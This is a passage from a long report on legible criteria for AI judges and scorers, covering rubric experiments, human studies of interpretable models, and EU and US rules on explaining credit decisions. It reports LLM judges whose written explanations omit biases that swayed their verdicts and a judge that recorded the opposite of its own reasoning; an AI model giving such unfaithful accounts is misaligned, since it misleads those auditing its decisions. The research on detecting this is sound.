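| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

The split rubric did worse in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Splitting may not be the only cause. The method set its weights using examples written by a language model, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted those examples too closely. Weights fitted to real expert scores might have done better.

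Of two other methods, one rewrote the rubric in more detail and the other tuned the prompt automatically. Neither was reliably better than the single rubric. On harmful requests, rewriting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436.

The report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The comparison was with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction mainly reflects the benefit of a stronger model, not the advantage of a simple method over a complex one. The models are also old now, and none of them was a reasoning model.

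#### When separate scoring helps

The biology task provides some evidence in the other direction. Each question came with a list of 1 to 22 specific items that a good answer should include, and one method checked each item separately. This reduced the error for all three smaller models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's falling from 0.263 to 0.155. The two larger models did slightly worse, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. On the DNA task, checking items separately was worse for all five models.

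Han and Kim also cite a 2026 study by Jessica Huynh and colleagues that compared automated judges with people on essay scoring and instruction following. Judging each criterion in a separate request tended to improve the judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that models agreed most with human raters on a dataset that needed one overall score. On another, where models scored six qualities, the best agreement was a kappa of only 0.321. The datasets contained different essays, so the number of scores may not explain the difference. Detailed descriptions in the instructions worked better for the overall score, and short keywords usually worked better for separate qualities. Adding explanations to help human readers may therefore make the judge less accurate.

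These results suggest that separate scoring is most promising when each criterion is a concrete item and the judge handles long lists poorly. It looks less useful for judging overall quality, where experts may consider several features together.

### Whether a judge's stated reasons are faithful

When a judge gives criterion scores as well as an overall verdict, a researcher can test whether the scores account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked judges to compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. They modelled the overall score $o$ as a weighted sum of the five criterion scores $f_j$:

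$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

A second version added squares and products of the scores to allow for criteria that interact. The better version left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 71% to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

These figures probably overstate how far the judges departed from the rubric. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the question. A judge could properly give correctness more weight on a maths problem than on a poem, and a single formula for all questions would leave some of that difference unexplained. The criterion scores were also very similar, with average rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs, so the five scores together provided little more information than one.

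Judges' written explanations are an even less reliable guide to what influenced a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. The newer date made GPT-4o 30 percentage points more likely to choose an answer on factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku 71 points more likely on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations.

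Two other models did mention the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but the labels still shifted their verdicts by more than 30 points. On creative writing, they hardly mentioned the dates. An auditor would miss most of this bias by reading only the explanations, but could detect it by swapping the labels.

Telling a judge to use explicit criteria doesn't necessarily help. Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one of two summaries and measured how far the verdicts shifted towards the padded one. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with no criteria, and 9 to 14 points when they told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the criteria, more of the judges' explanations also repeated the padding as if it were a strength. The evidence-locking step that had helped with source labels reduced the shift to at most 2 points.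 Tapwal and colleagues tested only five small open models and reported no margins of error.

An explanation can also be right when the verdict is wrong. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Han and Kim had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade a response that consisted entirely of questions. The model correctly explained that the response failed the first step, but then recorded the criterion as met. Someone who checked only the explanation would not notice that the developer's records contained the opposite result.

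### What an auditor can conclude from the rubric alone

An auditor who reads a rubric can object to its criteria, notice that an important one is missing, and find criteria that may conflict. Unless the rubric gives weights, the auditor can often say only what would follow if the criteria were prioritized in a particular way.

An auditor also needs to know the model and the full prompt, because both affect how strict the judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on tasks that included judging whether 600 answers were accurate. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although the judges' accuracy rarely changed much.

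*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that, within a rubric, judges came closest to human raters where a level's description referred to something visible in the text. A criterion such as "good for a learner at this stage" would therefore need more testing than one such as "contains a conclusion".

To find a missing priority, an auditor could write pairs of answers that differ on only two criteria, such as a complete but wordy answer and a concise one that omits a detail. Running each pair in both orders would show whether the judge consistently favors completeness or brevity, or just favors one position. Varying the size of the omission would then show roughly how large it must be before the judge picks the wordy answer.

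## Experiments on whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

The case for legible criteria assumes that people who read them will find the errors. In OpenAI's 45-second tests, people got better at judging solutions that a model had learned to make easy to check, but they read the solutions rather than an evaluator's criteria. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether seeing a model's formula helps people correct its mistakes.

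### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

The model estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a weighted sum, much like the lender's points formula. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw one version, either with its weights shown or as a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

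In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model doesn't account for that ratio, so its predictions for them were much too high. Its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment is $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one.

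People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants followed the two-feature formula no more closely than the eight-feature black box. Their adjusted estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it.

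People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who did not. For the two-bathroom apartment, there was no clear difference between the groups on this measure. That apartment was real and had a known price, which people with no model estimated more accurately than people with one. Among people with a model, those who saw the weights were less accurate.

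The later experiments changed the procedure to find out why. The last column of the table refers to the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No clear difference |
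| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a message about the unusual layout | No clear difference |

### Distraction and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The guessing step may also have contributed, because participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the formula guessed the prediction accurately, so the figure on their screen was too high for the apartment. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed below its prediction and had a better starting point.

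The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to depart further from the model's price, and among those who saw it, the effect of seeing the weights was no longer statistically significant. The effect disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment used earlier. For an even more unusual one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a smaller disadvantage may have remained (p = 0.10).

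These results fit the distraction account but don't prove it. This experiment used only the two-feature formula, which contains little information to overload people. The formula may instead have persuaded some people by giving a reason for the high price, and a warning about the layout would weaken that reason too. The confidence ratings provide little support for this alternative. People were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box in the first experiment, but the second found no significant difference. Tracking where participants looked would better separate the two explanations.

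The experiments suggest some simple precautions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's weights until someone asks to see them. For instance, a teacher checking an automated essay grader could mark the essay before seeing the grader's score on each criterion.

### People who know the field

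In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The first group used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the second used models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, sometimes shown with a chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

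Participants predicted a model's output for a given student or house and named the model's most important feature overall. They did not perform significantly differently with readable models than with black boxes on either task, and they rated the readable models as more confusing. They did worst on the second task with the decision tree because they tended to pick the feature at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, even though the instructions listed the important features.

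Those instructions also make the black box look better. Every participant received a summary of which features mattered most, so even the plain random forest came with a partial explanation. Some people also misread the second task and named the most important feature for the case in front of them instead of for the whole model. The study is good evidence that a tree or a formula isn't self-explanatory, but weaker evidence that people understand a black box with no summary.

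Bell and colleagues also measured accuracy against the recorded grades and sale prices. The best black box and the best readable model were within about one percentage point of each other on both datasets. On the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the best black box was correct 85% of the time and the best readable model 78%. However, participants used a different black box, a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

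Participants in this study did not have to decide whether a prediction was wrong. Testing whether people can anticipate a model's output is a poor substitute for testing whether they can spot its mistakes, because in the apartment experiments the people who could best anticipate the model were also among those who corrected it least.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could recognise errors in image recognition, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. One of the models was the type of bird-recognition network that Rudin and colleagues offer as an interpretable alternative. Across the methods tested, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions with explanations and had to choose the correct one, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers had already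 simplified some of the explanations. One model used a tree with 511 decision points, which participants in a pilot found overwhelming, so the main study asked people to make only the last two decisions.

Professionals working on real cases did not do better with explanations either. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, 500 in each condition. They took 79 seconds per transaction with the data alone and 51 seconds when they also saw a model's risk score. When they were also given a list of the features behind the score, they took 58 to 67 seconds, depending on the method that produced the list, and their decisions were not significantly better. With two of the three methods, they were significantly more likely to say they were sure. Their decisions were about as good with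 lists of irrelevant features, such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparison.

### Checking language models and judges

Research on language models gives mixed results on whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the model's answer was wrong, participants recovered from the error 47.5% of the time with the model's explanation and 27.5% of the time with only its answer. With the explanation, they also agreed more often with correct answers. Explanations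 may have helped here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas checking a factual claim often requires outside knowledge.

Showing people arguments for both possible answers may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who read both were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the study found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

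All of these experiments concern explanations of single answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people check language-model judges mostly compare the people's verdicts with the judges'. They do not directly test whether reading a rubric helps anyone find its faults. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, three people relabelled 1,000 responses using the same rubric as the judges. This can reveal that a judge misapplies the rubric, but not that the rubric itself is faulty, because people and judges who follow the same bad instruction will agree.

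*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marking with that of an expert committee on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded 85 and 90 points to answers by two other models. The committee gave the answers lower marks and identified legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o had largely overlooked. These errors came to light because experts had marked the same answers, and reading the criteria would not have revealed them.

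*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with reference labels for each rubric item. In one case, the rubric required output in Chinese, but the judge accepted English because the user had written in English. The rubric was clear, and someone who read only the rubric would have expected the judge to reject the English output.

*EvalAssist* (2025) presents a tool that lets users test criteria on examples and revise them until they feel confident in the results. This is probably better than only reading the criteria, but feeling confident is a poor reason to stop revising, as the fraud analysts showed.

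### How much accuracy people say they would give up

People may want readable models even if they seldom catch the mistakes. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business. Each question offered a prediction from a readable rule or from a black box, and gave the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms (for example, 72% instead of 75%). At a 5% loss, the share fell by about 20 percentage points. At least 30% still chose the rule at a 25% loss, or about 56% accuracy instead of 75%. The participants had nothing at stake, so they might choose differently in a real decision. In the *HIVE* studies, people wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch to it.

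The answer also depends on what the decision is about. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two British citizens' juries, in which 36 people heard experts and deliberated for five days. The jurors then chose among three hypothetical systems:

| Decision | Below expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Above expert accuracy, no explanation |
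|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured explanations hoped they would help people find and correct bias, but the experiments give some reason to doubt this. The jurors also wanted individuals to learn how to improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant could benefit from a reason in this way without finding any fault in the system.

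*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high. But when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so at high stakes. The choice was extreme because the fully explainable system was "not at all accurate". Rudin would object that all these surveys impose a trade-off that often doesn't exist.

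### Expert auditors with more time

Supporters of legible criteria can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong readers. A layperson pricing an apartment has little time and is thinking about that apartment, while an expert auditor may have days and can check something specific, such as whether the formula ever rewards something worthless.

The apartment study offers some support for this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The weights helped them predict what kind of apartment the model would get wrong, even though the same weights seemed to distract people pricing a single apartment.

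This is only one example, from a team examining its own model. The fraud analysts were experts, but they were deciding individual cases, and the explanations they saw came from methods applied afterwards to a random forest. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well they would audit a readable formula. The committees that set e-rater's weights had a task closer to that, but committee 1 still increased the influence of essay length while lowering the stated weight for length.

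Researchers could test this directly by planting a known fault in a rubric, such as a criterion that rewards padding, and giving expert auditors a day to find it. Some auditors would receive only the rubric, some only a set of verdicts, and some both. Another group would receive a sound rubric, to show how often auditors report faults that aren't there.

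## European law: the right to an explanation of a credit score

Most people in those experiments had little personal stake in the predictions they checked. Someone whom a company has just turned down has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In the European Union, that person also has a legal right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The leading case on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

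Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

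### A refusal that contradicted the score

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to give her more information than it had already sent, because of a trade secret.

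D&B lost in 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court found was not enough to show how the score came about. D&B then gave CK no more information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the CJEU what D&B had to disclose.

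The Vienna court had noticed that the information D&B gave CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had marked her as not creditworthy, even for €10 a month.

D&B's explanation seems to have been unfaithful. Equal weighting is easy to understand, but a calculation that rates CK's credit as very good can't explain why a company refused her for poor credit. D&B may have described a different calculation or left out a later step. CK could tell something was wrong only because the stated score contradicted the refusal. If D&B had sent an equally inaccurate explanation that ended in a low score, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

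The CJEU did not decide which explanation was right, since national courts establish the facts. If D&B had not sent CK the profile it made for the operator, she could obtain it as part of her personal data. D&B would also have to explain why the profile differed from the score it had given her.

### What the explanation must contain

According to the CJEU, CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step in detail. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

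The CJEU reached this result partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text uses "meaningful", while the Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance. The English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It also relied on the purpose of the right, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it.

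The judgment states that CK must be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but the addition fits the ruling because a list of inputs alone would not explain a procedure.

### The expert's list

The Vienna court had already appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose, and the expert's list was much closer to what an auditor would want.

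| What the expert asked for | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| CK's personal data behind each factor | D&B must show which data it used, and CK can obtain a copy |
| The mathematical formula | Not enough by itself if it is complex, and not always necessary |
| The value CK received for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | No specific ruling |
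| Scores that D&B calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's | A court or data protection authority must first weigh other people's rights |

With the first four items, CK or someone helping her could have recalculated the score. The last item would have shown whether D&B used the same rule for everyone. The Vienna court thought that without all of this, no one could check whether the information was consistent and accurate. It asked the CJEU whether CK had to receive enough information to find out if the decision was based on the stated method. The ruling does not require this, so CK is entitled to a true explanation but has limited means of checking whether she has received one.

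The objection to formulas applies only to complex ones. A lender that used a short rule list like the one for predicting reoffending in Florida could probably comply by printing the list and marking the rule that applied. Legible criteria make compliance easier, though the judgment doesn't require them.

### What would have changed the result

The CJEU also suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

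Under the points formula from the beginning, the lender approves anyone above 600. An applicant refused with 570 points would have been approved with one fewer missed payment (620 points) or two more years in the job (610 points).

A lender can produce a counterfactual statement for an opaque model by changing one entry and running the model again, without anyone having to understand the weights. If the lender uses the model that produced the score, the statement is correct about the change it describes, so it avoids the problem of giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

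Explanations of how different data would have changed the result can still leave out a great deal. With 10 yes-or-no inputs, there are 10 single changes and 45 pairs of changes to try. If one fewer missed payment would have reversed a refusal, and so would a different postcode, a lender that mentioned only the missed payment would be telling the truth but hiding the criterion people would most want to challenge. The judgment does not specify which variations a company must report. A strict national court could ask for all the data the scorer took into account, including combinations that matter.

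A counterfactual that is right for one applicant may also be wrong for the next. A points formula subtracts the same amount, say 50 points, for anyone's missed payment, but an opaque model might count it heavily against a 25-year-old and hardly at all against a 50-year-old. Neither applicant could learn of this difference from their own explanation.

Some of the changes may be impossible or unreasonable to make. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. If D&B told her that she would have passed with a different address, she would learn little about how to improve her credit but would have good reason to contest the refusal. Helping her contest it is closer to what the CJEU says the right is for.

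### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A court can order full or partial disclosure, as long as it goes no further than necessary to protect the person's rights. The person should still receive some information.

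At least one outsider can therefore see the method, whereas ProPublica's reporters could only approximate the COMPAS formula. What this outsider must do with the method is less clear. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could use the secret material to check independently that the company's explanation was accurate, but the ruling only addresses balancing rights to determine what the person can see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them. The authorities would probably need technical help, since the Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to specify what D&B should hand over.

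### When a score counts as a decision

D&B calculated the score, but the operator refused the contract. CK's right to an explanation from D&B therefore depended on whether a score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU paused CK's case until it had answered that question in *Case C-634/21* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court saw that this could leave her with no explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not owe her one if it hadn't made the decision, and the lender did not know how the score had been calculated.

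Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that Article 22 covers only decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The main difficulty was whether a score is a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the CJEU held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court accepted that a poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

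The test depends on how the lender uses the score, so the rule can cover the same scorer at one bank but not at another. If a bank's staff read every file and often approve people with poor scores, its applicants may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). This could exclude many uses of AI evaluators in which a person makes the final choice, such as a recruiter working from a ranked list.

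### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Its stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, and many of the uses listed in its Annex III involve scoring people. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include marking exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and calculating credit scores that can deny someone a loan. An automated essay scorer could therefore fall under the Act if a European school used it to decide who passed.

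*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of one of these systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on a high-risk system's output, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
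| Who must explain | The company that controls the data | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the "main elements" of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. When a lender draws strongly on a credit score, the GDPR will usually provide that right.

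The explanation required by Article 86 may also be less detailed. Suppose a recruiter tells a rejected applicant that software ranked her 140th of 200 and that he interviewed only the top 20. He has described the role of the system and the main element of the decision, but he has told her nothing about how the software ranks applicants. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues for a more demanding reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), in which the ruling in CK's case would also define the right in Article 86 and explanations would help people recognise violations such as biased data or missing human oversight.

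BEUC points out that both laws use the word "meaningful" and protect fundamental rights. The argument is reasonable, but Article 86 doesn't mention the logic of the system, the phrase the CJEU had to interpret. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to settle the matter. It also wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain.

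#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Shortly before the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

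The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, because the amended *Article 113* does not list it among the exceptions to the general date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems and no separate date for Article 86. Someone who relied on Article 86 today would probably face the objection that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

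Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit scorer for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. None of this affects CK's rights under the GDPR.

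### Whether an opaque scorer can comply

European law requires a readable and faithful explanation of an individual result. It doesn't require the criteria to be legible, and the person need not be able to work out the result from the explanation. The ruling in CK's case also doesn't make a lender show that an interpretable model would have been less accurate, a requirement Rudin proposed for high-stakes decisions. A lender can keep its most accurate model and explain the results afterwards, so the law by itself makes lenders give up little or no accuracy for legibility.

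On a stricter reading, a list of counterfactuals would not be enough, because it describes the model's behaviour without stating the principles the lender actually applied. The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. If that is true of a lender's model, the lender can't state those principles. Courts will probably be more lenient, since the CJEU itself proposed counterfactuals as an acceptable explanation. But the CJEU left the decision to the national court, so lenders with opaque models have less certainty than lenders with a points formula.

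Having a language model write reasons for each refusal would be riskier, because those reasons might not reflect how the decision was made. Such reasons would breach the requirement to explain what the lender actually applied, but the applicant would have trouble proving the breach.

Applicants have one advantage over the participants in the apartment experiments because they know their own history. A woman who reads that she has two missed payments can tell if that is wrong. She is much less able to notice that the scorer penalises missed payments too heavily, or that it treats her neighbours differently. The right to an explanation is therefore better suited to finding errors in one person's data than faults in the criteria.

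Data protection authorities are better placed to find those faults. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work, including the formula and other people's scores. An authority could run the scorer on thousands of past applicants, change one detail at a time, and compare the results with the explanations the applicants received.

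## United States law: reasons for credit denials and the Houston teacher scores

Applicants refused credit in the United States have been entitled to specific reasons since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Unlike the European right in the Austrian credit case, this one applies whether or not the decision was automated. It also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms, or refuses to raise a credit limit.

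Congress expected that giving reasons for credit denials would help applicants. The legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives examples of reasons, such as having lived in the area only a short time, having recently changed jobs, or having too much debt. Applicants who know the reason can try to improve their position or correct a mistake in the lender's file. Congress also hoped that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less likely to discriminate.

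The detailed rules are in Regulation B. A lender must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the passing score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

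That rule requires faithful reasons but very little detail. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or explaining why the factor matters. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score, usually with up to four factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its own reasons for refusing credit, such as overdue debts.

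### Choosing the reasons from a scorecard

A lender that uses a points formula has a score for every factor but still has to decide which factors were the principal reasons for a denial. The commentary allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. It also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

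Suppose a lender scores four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. It refuses a woman who has 140.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 70 | 15 | 95 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 40 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
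| Total | 140 | 205 | 65 | 240 | 100 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list "time in current job" and "existing debt" if it compared the applicant with people who just passed, but "payment history" and "time in current job" if it compared her with all applicants. Her payment history is well below the average for all applicants, but it stands out less among people who barely passed because they tend to have poor payment histories too. Either pair would comply with Regulation B, although the first might lead her to pay off debt and the second to worry about late payments.

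Listing all four factors would avoid the disagreement, but would give length of residence the same prominence as factors that lost her far more points. She couldn't learn from either pair of reasons that she was 60 points short, or how many points any change would gain her. She could still catch a factual error. If she has been in her job for nine years, the reason "time in current job" would strongly suggest that the lender's file is wrong, but she couldn't tell from the letter whether the scorecard gives too few points for nine years.

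### Attribution methods for opaque models

Both methods in the commentary need a separate score for each factor. A neural network or a random forest gives only an overall score, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. To find the principal reasons for a denial, a lender using such a model needs an attribution method, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs.

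A credit model might deduct 80 points for missed payments and 80 for high debt, but only 100 for both together, because they are often signs of the same trouble. It might also deduct 40 points for a short time in the current job, whatever else is in the application. An applicant with all three problems would then score 140 points lower than someone with none.

One attribution method removes a single problem at a time and reruns the model. Without the missed payments, the applicant would lose 120 points instead of 140, a gain of 20. The applicant would also gain 20 points without the high debt, and 40 with a longer time in the job.

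Another method, the Shapley value, adds the problems one by one to an applicant who has none, and averages the effect of each problem over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[L\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - L\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here $L(S)$ is the number of points someone with the set of problems $S$ loses, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of problems that come before problem $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $n$ is the number of problems. Missed payments take away 80 points if they come before high debt and 20 if they come after it, so their average is 50.

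| Problem | Gain from removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 50 |
| High debt | 20 | 50 |
| Short time in job | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 140 |

Time in the job is the main reason by one method and the least important by the other. Both results are calculated correctly. The first column shows what the applicant would gain by fixing one problem, and the second divides the whole loss among the factors. With a points formula, the two methods would agree as long as they used the same reference applicant, because each factor lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is in the file. Additive models, such as the winning entry in the FICO challenge, have the same advantage.

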